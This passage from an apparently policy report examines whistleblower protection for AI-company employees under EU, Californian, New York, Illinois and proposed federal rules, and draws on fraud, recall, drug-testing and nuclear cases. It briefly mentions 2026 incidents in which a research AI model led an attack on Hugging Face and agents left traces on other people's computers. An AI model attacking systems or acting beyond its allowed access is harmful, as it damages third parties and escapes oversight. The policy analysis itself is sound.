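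In the EU, an engineer could report the false system card if the company had also misled the AI Office. She could probably report the alarming result too. The AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company that ignored such a result might be breaking the law even if it had no duty to publish it. The Directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach. The EU thus protects many reports of danger by legally requiring companies to address the danger.

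This approach can miss models that haven't been released. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so the European duties may not have applied to it.

The Directive also does little for employees in the United States. According to METR, its enforceable protections cover people whose contracts are governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report through the AI Office's tool, but California's general statute protects reports about federal, state and local law, not European law. If her company retaliated, she might have little to rely on except its commitment under the Code.

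### Proposals in Congress

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who report dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect them without requiring companies to disclose anything. It would cover reports of violations of law and of substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security. It would also bar companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them.

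In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the proposal, consider the amendment its best chance of reaching a vote. They write that it improves on the original by including contractors. They also give some credit to the Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower provisions.

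All three were still proposals in late August 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be introduced again.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which had not become law by early December 2026, would oversee companies through a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The regulator would also matter to whistleblowers. LawAI found that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so an employee protected by Grassley's bill might have no one to report to who could stop a release. Ganz and Koch consider whistleblower protections and an agency with the power to act equally important.

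Federal law could also reduce what employees can report under state law. Cooley reports that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress overrode SB 53's disclosure duties without replacing them, most employees in California would no longer have violations of those duties to report. Employees in New York and Illinois could probably still report a substantial and specific danger, because the general employment statutes that protect such reports don't depend on any AI law.

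### Protection without disclosure duties

There is a case for relying on a law like Grassley's alone, without disclosure rules. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, who preferred the danger test when California's working group was drafting its report, are associated with the view that whistleblower protection is a light form of regulation. Such a law costs a company almost nothing unless an employee has something serious to report. Lawmakers don't have to choose a computing threshold that better training methods may soon make obsolete, or guess which kinds of incident to list. A company also can't weaken the rule by writing a vague framework, since the test concerns the danger and not the company's promises.

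In the worked example, the mandate raised the chance that a hazard becomes known from 0.36 to 0.68 without any change in how often insiders spoke. To reach 0.68 without the mandate, insiders would have to reveal 60 percent of hazards instead of 20 percent. If better protection doubled their share to 40 percent, the chance would rise to 0.52, half as much as it rose with the mandate.

Insiders would also have no published standard to measure their employer against, a difficulty these invented numbers leave out. Logs that prove a broken promise, as in the earlier example of the skipped test, are weak evidence of danger, so they would help an engineer much less under the danger standard alone. The company could even stop publishing system cards, leaving no false statement for her to correct.

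If an employee has an alarming result, the danger standard protects her even when the company has kept every promise, whereas a law limited to violations may not. Disclosure duties therefore help most when information is missing or false, and the danger standard helps most when the company may lawfully keep bad news to itself.

The two can also strengthen each other. A judge or official may struggle to decide whether a test score represents a "substantial" danger. If the company's own framework requires stronger safeguards for a model with that score, the engineer can cite it as evidence that her belief was reasonable. Defenders of the lighter approach can answer that companies published frameworks and system cards before any law required them, so she might have a standard to cite anyway. But a company can withdraw a document it published voluntarily when that document becomes inconvenient.

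Among the American laws, Illinois's law comes closest to combining both kinds of protection with a published standard, though its framework and audit duties will not apply until 2028. The table compares the designs as of early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Must companies disclose? | Who could safely report a false system card? | Who could safely report an alarming result that no law required the company to disclose? | Dates and status |
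|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and the general statute | Yes | Any employee, to the authorities or inside the company | Covered safety staff who reasonably fear a catastrophe | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act and section 740 | Yes | Any employee or individual contractor, usually after telling a supervisor | The same people, if they reasonably believe the danger is substantial and specific | Section 740 in force; RAISE Act from January 1, 2027 |
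| Illinois, SB 315 and the Whistleblower Act | Yes, with yearly audits | Any employee, possibly even to the press | Any employee with a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger, to a government agency or supervisor | SB 315 from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Yes, mostly to the AI Office | Workers under EU law, if the company also misled the AI Office | Probably the same workers, if the company failed to address a systemic risk | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement and the Directive's protection since August 2, 2026 |
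| Grassley's bill and the defense amendment | No | Employees, if the falsehood breaks another law or hides a substantial and specific danger; the amendment adds contractors | The same people, if the danger is substantial and specific | Proposed in May 2025 and June 2026; lapse if not passed by January 3, 2027 |

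## What older industries show about required reports and insiders

American companies in finance, cars, drugs, chemicals and nuclear power have had to file reports with the government for decades, and some have filed false ones or none at all. SB 53 is less than a year old, so these industries offer a better chance of learning how false or missing reports are discovered, and whether companies become more honest after an insider exposes them.

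Most of this evidence is limited because researchers can usually study only the frauds that somebody exposed. Accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee observe in Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* that studying detected fraud "does not tell us how much undetected fraud is occurring". If employees exposed a sixth of the known frauds, we still couldn't tell from that how many others they knew about but didn't report.

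### Who exposes false accounts

Public companies must publish audited accounts, so accounting fraud usually means that a required report was false. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) tried to identify who first exposed each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded those against smaller companies, those dismissed by judges, those settled for less than $3 million and several other groups. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. To find out who exposed each fraud, they used news searches that returned about 800 articles per case.

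Employees exposed the fraud in 17 percent of the cases, auditors in 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts, in 7 percent. The press and regulators from outside finance each accounted for 13 percent. Dyck and colleagues conclude that detecting fraud "takes a village". Victims, researchers, reporters and officials likewise exposed the AI incidents of 2026, but no employee is known to have exposed any of them.

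The method probably undercounts employees. Sherron Watkins is known as the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* because its reporting had already started the scandal. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the reporter may also get the credit. The frauds are also only alleged. Companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some cases may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

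Employees have an advantage in detecting fraud because they come across evidence in their ordinary work. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information raises the probability of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points. But this effect disappears when they give more weight to cases with larger settlements, and the press's share of detections rises to 24 percent. Outsiders apparently find a fraud worth investigating when it is big enough.

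This is encouraging for people who think outsiders can police AI companies, though it may not carry over to AI. A large accounting fraud leaves traces in a company's cash, debts, and dealings with suppliers and customers, which a determined reporter can follow. A dangerous model that a company uses only internally may leave no such traces.

The study also contains a hint of substitution. In October 2002 a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The share of known frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 percent, and the SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent, so everyone else's combined share fell by 23 percentage points. But employees might have exposed as many frauds as before while auditors found additional ones.

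### What employees risk and what they can gain

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, also protected employees who exposed fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection had any effect, though their sample ended only two years after the act passed.

The employees in the study had good reason to doubt that the law would protect them. In 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. In 82 percent of the cases where employees gave their names, they alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not do it again. These employees had decided that speaking up was worthwhile, so those who stayed silent may have expected even worse.

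Money seems to have made more difference. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Such cases are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in all other industries. Health care may differ in other ways that make fraud easier for staff to see, but the gap persisted after controls for differences between industries.

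Congress extended the idea to securities fraud in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. Whistleblowers don't have to be employees. Chicago Booth describes a former surgeon in Brazil who reported a kickback scheme at the local unit of Zimmer Biomet, a maker of medical devices. The company paid a $30 million penalty in 2017, and he received $4.5 million.

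The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The year before, it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still considers the agency stingy.

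Over the same period, the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Awards can be high while enforcement falls because the SEC pays them only after it has won a case and collected the money, often years after the tip. So a good year for awards is poor evidence of how many frauds whistleblowers are exposing now.

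The number of tips is also a poor guide. The SEC received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. Whistleblowers classed 11 percent of the tips as about corporate disclosures and financials, the category closest to a false safety report. The agency also issued final orders denying awards to 275 people, so it has to spend much effort on claims it denies.

The SEC's descriptions of individual cases better show what an insider adds. In one, the agency was already investigating when a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to its staff, identified witnesses and documents, and helped them draft subpoenas. An insider could give California's Attorney General similar help if OpenAI is withholding records from him, as he alleges.

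*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched government records of employees' allegations with all enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and staff paid higher penalties, guilty executives served longer sentences and regulators began proceedings sooner. Whistleblowers may be drawn to the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway, but that would not as easily explain why proceedings began sooner.

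If California copied the SEC's whistleblower rewards, a single violation of SB 53 would never qualify for one, because the fine could not exceed the SEC's threshold of $1 million. Even without that threshold, an engineer who received 30 percent of the maximum fine would get $300,000, perhaps less than a year's pay. A reward large enough to matter would require much higher fines or money from another source.

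If an AI company used a false safety report to sell a model to a federal agency, it might be open to a claim under the False Claims Act, and that claim could be worth far more to an employee than anything in SB 53. But the Act concerns fraud against the government, so it would not help an employee whose company had misled only the public.

### Do companies report more honestly afterward?

In the worked example, most of the value of whistleblowing came from companies telling the truth because they feared exposure. Several studies of company accounts provide evidence on whether real companies do this.

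Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared the later financial accounts of companies that an employee had accused with those of similar companies. The sample consisted of 317 public companies whose employees complained to the Labor Department between 2003 and 2010 of retaliation for whistleblowing, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. Misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell significantly at the accused companies, and the improvement lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation.

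Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that a complaint warns managers that regulators may look at the company more closely. This is plausible, but another possibility is that employees tend to complain when a company's accounting is at its worst, and a better year often follows an unusually bad one whether or not anyone complains. The comparison with similar companies reduces this problem but does not remove it. The sample also leaves out employees who suffered no retaliation or never filed a complaint about it, and a company that listens to its staff may respond differently from one that punishes them.

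Managers also have reason to care about how investors react to whistleblowing. *Whistle-Blowing* found that share prices fell after public allegations. The fall was much larger than average, at 7.3 percent, when employees accused a company of manipulating its earnings, which is the accusation most like one of filing a false mandated disclosure.

Exposure can also change the behavior of companies that nobody has accused. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) examines leaks of customer information from banks in tax havens. After the first leak, customers suddenly withdrew deposits from tax havens, though they did not necessarily start paying their taxes. Banks known to assist tax evasion lost market value, and those most deeply involved lost the most. Banks with no known ties to evasion lost none. Later leaks had similar but smaller effects. The customers feared that their own bank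 would be next. AI developers may have had a similar fear when they searched their records after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Dodd-Frank study

The most direct test of deterrence is Berger and Lee's *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). The test was difficult to design because Dodd-Frank applied to almost all public companies at once, leaving no obvious comparison group.

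Berger and Lee found a comparison group in older state laws. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia rewarded people who exposed a broad range of frauds against the state, including financial fraud. If such a state's pension fund owned shares in a company, false accounts could count as a fraud against the state. Companies with these shareholders therefore already faced the risk of paid whistleblowers before Dodd-Frank, while for other companies the risk was new. Berger and Lee compared how the two groups' accounts changed between 2008 and 2014, using data on more than 1,800 companies.

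The study couldn't observe hidden fraud, so it used the F-score, which estimates how likely it is that a company has manipulated its accounts. The score is based on factors such as the company's accruals (income and costs recorded before any cash changes hands), performance and outside financing. After Dodd-Frank, the probability of fraud on this measure fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others, depending on the statistical model.

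Berger and Lee also estimate the value of this reduction in fraud. They use estimates from other research that 11.2 percent of large public companies are engaged in fraud and that fraud costs shareholders 1.7 percent of market value a year. A 17 percent reduction, the middle of their range, would prevent fraud at 1.9 percent of companies and save 0.29 percent of market value a year, or $290 million for every $100 billion of market value.

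The study's main weakness is the F-score, which can fall because a company's business or borrowing has changed, even if its managers are no more honest. The study also doesn't weigh the program's costs. But Dodd-Frank may also have deterred some fraud at the comparison companies, in which case the true effect is larger than the estimate.

A second study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), points to the same conclusion. It relies partly on accruals, looking for companies whose figures are abnormal for them. The post also recounts earlier work, which found that companies that had lobbied over the whistleblower program had weaker internal compliance systems than others and put less emphasis on reports from employees. Some of the companies that complained may therefore have had the most to fear.

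In the worked example, companies reported 60 percent of hazards under the mandate. The mandate and whistleblowing were complements only if whistleblowing's deterrent effect was large enough that losing it would push that share below 52 percent.

If the threat of whistleblowing reduces concealment by 12 percent, the bottom of Berger and Lee's range, companies would report about 55 percent of hazards without that threat. Whistleblowing would add 0.13 to the chance that a hazard becomes known, less than the 0.16 it added before the mandate, so the mandate and whistleblowing would be substitutes. If the reduction is 22 percent, the top of the range, companies would report 49 percent of hazards without the threat. Whistleblowing would add 0.19, so the two would be complements. The change from substitutes to complements happens at about 17 percent, the middle of the range.

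This calculation combines invented numbers with an estimate from another industry, so it can't settle anything about AI. It does suggest that a realistic amount of deterrence could decide the result either way. The estimate may understate the total effect of whistleblowing, because Berger and Lee measured only what rewards added to existing whistleblower protections. But SB 53 offers no rewards, so its effect could be smaller than the estimate; Berger and Lee found that state laws deterred more fraud when they offered larger rewards.

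None of these studies tests complementarity directly. Researchers would have to compare the effect of the same whistleblower law at companies with heavy and light disclosure duties, but the companies in these samples all had to publish accounts.

### Companies that confess to pollution

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The theory of self-reporting predicts that a company will use this offer mainly when it expects the agency to find the violations anyway.

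Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement measures against them, and if disclosure brought immunity. This suggests that companies report their own violations partly because regulators are watching them.

Other evidence is less favorable. Researchers compared 551 companies that used the EPA's offer in fiscal 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the agency had caught breaking the law. They found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made companies more likely to come forward. The choice of comparison group may have hidden an effect, because companies that the EPA catches have probably had more inspections than most. The researchers also found that companies used the offer more for paperwork violations than for serious emissions. A regulator that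 only counted disclosures could easily overestimate how much it was learning about serious pollution.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators took companies' self-reports of violations as a sign of good behavior and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. On average, facilities that committed to policing themselves then had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But when Toffel and Short separated the facilities by past record, they found strong evidence of improvement among those with clean records and none among those with a history of violations.

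Regulators were therefore right to relax their scrutiny of some companies that reported themselves, but had less reason to do so for others. The danger for AI policy is that a developer may earn less scrutiny by sending the state prompt and polished incident notifications, even though these show only what it chose to report. Other agencies offer reduced scrutiny more openly. *Coming Clean…and Cleaning Up?*, an earlier draft of the study, describes a federal program that exempts companies with good safety programs and low injury rates from routine workplace inspections.

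*Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on Short and Toffel's later work, reports that companies keep their promises to police themselves more because regulators are watching than because regulators threaten them. Short adds that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". Employees can do the same from inside the company.

### Hyundai's late recalls

In the United States, a manufacturer that determines a vehicle has a safety defect must start the recall by telling the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. Drivers can notice that their engines are failing, and many complain to the agency, but they can't see when the company's engineers worked out why.

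In 2016, Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had worked at Hyundai for about 25 years, took internal documents about engine defects to NHTSA and to South Korean authorities. Hyundai fired him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets.

In November 2020 NHTSA announced settlements with Hyundai and its affiliate Kia, after finding that they had been too slow to recall more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given the agency inaccurate information. The penalties totaled $210 million. The companies had to pay $81 million up front, and the rest was required safety spending and penalties due only if they broke the agreements. A year later NHTSA paid Kim more than $24 million, its first whistleblower award. This was about 30 percent of the upfront sum, the highest share the law allows.

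The case resembles a likely dispute under SB 53 over when a company "discovered" an incident. In both systems, a company can delay a report by not formally reaching a conclusion, and an insider who was present for the discussions can tell officials that it had reached one.

It is less clear whether Kim's disclosure made later reports more honest. The settlements required the companies to hire an independent auditor and required Hyundai to build a testing laboratory in the United States, so any improvement in their reports was due to those requirements as well as to Kim. Most of his effect depended on an agency that could order changes.

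### Ranbaxy's test dates

Drug makers must show that their products remain stable on the shelf. They test samples at set intervals, such as three, six and nine months, and report the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic drugs, reported that it had run tests on the proper dates. It had run some of them weeks or months later, and several on the same day or within a few days of one another. The reports looked complete and appeared to show the correct intervals between tests. This is a real counterpart to the false system card in the earlier example.

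In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy executive, checked the company's data at his superior's request and found that it had fabricated test results for many products. Thakur raised this inside the company, resigned in 2005 and contacted the FDA. Inspectors visited a Ranbaxy factory early in 2006, and in 2008 the agency blocked imports of about 30 of the company's drugs. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received more than $48 million under the False Claims Act.

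The guilty plea came eight years after his report. The investigation did not immediately stop the false reporting. Some of the false statements that the company admitted were in reports from 2006 and 2007, after he had gone to the FDA and its inspectors had visited.

Ranbaxy's guilty plea did not stop the misconduct either. In January 2014 the FDA barred ingredients from another Ranbaxy plant, where inspectors had found staff retesting materials that failed until they got an acceptable result. An AI company could similarly repeat a safety evaluation with small changes and publish only the best score, which would itself be genuine. FDA inspectors could look for the discarded results in the plant's records, but no California official is entitled to do this routinely at an AI company.

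Wilde found an average improvement across hundreds of companies, and one bad case doesn't refute that. But the FDA had to keep going back to Ranbaxy, which suggests that a single scandal is not always enough to deter a company, even though people often picture deterrence that way.

### Nuclear plants and their resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires information from plant operators to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Operators must also report information with significant implications for public safety, even if no other rule requires it. SB 53 has no such general reporting duty, and its ban on misleading statements doesn't go as far as requiring complete information.

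The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, so it doesn't rely on operators' honesty. Workers can talk to the inspectors in private, and notices at the plant explain how. Federal law forbids retaliation. Under its allegations program, the agency follows up workers' concerns and tells them what it found. It has also published counts of the allegations it received and those it substantiated for individual reactor sites. California's annual summaries of covered employees' reports, by contrast, need not name companies, so readers may be unable to tell whether all the reports came from one developer.

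A low share of substantiated allegations at a plant can be hard to interpret, because workers may have been mistaken or inspectors may have been unable to find evidence of something that did happen.

Even this system missed a serious case. In 2001 the NRC asked operators about cracks in fittings on the lids of their reactors. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, persuaded the agency to let it delay an inspection and keep the plant running into 2002. When the inspection took place that March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the plant, and paid $28 million.

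The false answers came to light when somebody finally had to inspect the metal. They had gone uncorrected for months, even though the plant had a duty of complete accuracy, resident inspectors and a protected channel for workers. A frontier developer has no single part that an inspector could examine in the same way. The closest equivalent would be tests that an outsider designs and runs on an unreleased model.

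### How far AI companies resemble these

The older industries gave insiders three kinds of support that California gives AI employees only in part or not at all.

| | What makes a report false | Who checks on site | Reward for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Accounting rules common to all companies | Outside auditors | 10 to 30 percent of sanctions over $1 million |
| Cars | A recall or defect report that departs from federal rules | NHTSA investigators, when they open a case | 10 to 30 percent of sanctions over $1 million |
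| Drugs | Tests that departed from the approved method or schedule | FDA inspectors | 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers for fraud against it |
| Nuclear plants | Any material inaccuracy or omission | Resident inspectors | None |
| Frontier AI in California | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or a departure from the company's own framework | Nobody routinely | None |

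The standard determines how much an insider has to prove. Thakur could compare the date on a report with the date in a laboratory record. An engineer who knows of a skipped test can make a similar comparison, so this part of the older experience should transfer well. An employee who thinks her company has misjudged a model's autonomy would find the error harder to prove, because there is no agreed method for assessing autonomy. Berger and Lee's study also depends on common standards. They could compute the same score for 1,800 companies because all of them file the same kind of accounts.

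Inspectors matter because they can act on what an insider tells them. Kim, Thakur and the SEC's informants all went to agencies with trained investigators who knew the industry. In most of the successful cases, the employee told officials where to look, and they then found the evidence. Illinois will have something comparable when its yearly audits begin in 2028.

Rewards may matter less than the securities studies suggest. The NRC doesn't pay workers for allegations, yet they bring it some every year. Workers may find it easier to speak to an inspector who works on site than to write to an unfamiliar state office. A state that didn't want to pay AI employees for tips could perhaps get some of the same benefit by placing an official or an independent evaluator in their workplace.

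In the older industries, outsiders also did more to expose problems. Engines stall, patients fail to recover, and a company with invented profits eventually runs out of cash. Victims, reporters and lawyers notice such failures, and they exposed many of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. A dangerous capability in an AI model can stay harmless and invisible for months, then contribute to a catastrophe the first time someone uses it. If outsiders are less able to notice AI hazards than accounting frauds, we should expect employees to reveal a larger share of the AI hazards that become known. The incidents of 2026 didn't follow this pattern, but nearly all of them involved agents that had left traces on other people's computers.

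The last difference is the number of companies. Researchers can detect a 12 percent change across 1,800 companies, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and nearly all of them come under SB 53 or a similar law. A statistical study is unlikely to show whether whistleblowing has made them more honest. A better approach may be the one Dyck, Morse and Zingales used to estimate hidden fraud. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clants had to hire new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for their predecessor's mistakes. The researchers used the additional frauds that emerged to estimate how many usually go undetected. A state could make a similar estimate by sending new evaluators into a few AI companies without warning and comparing what they found with what those companies had filed.
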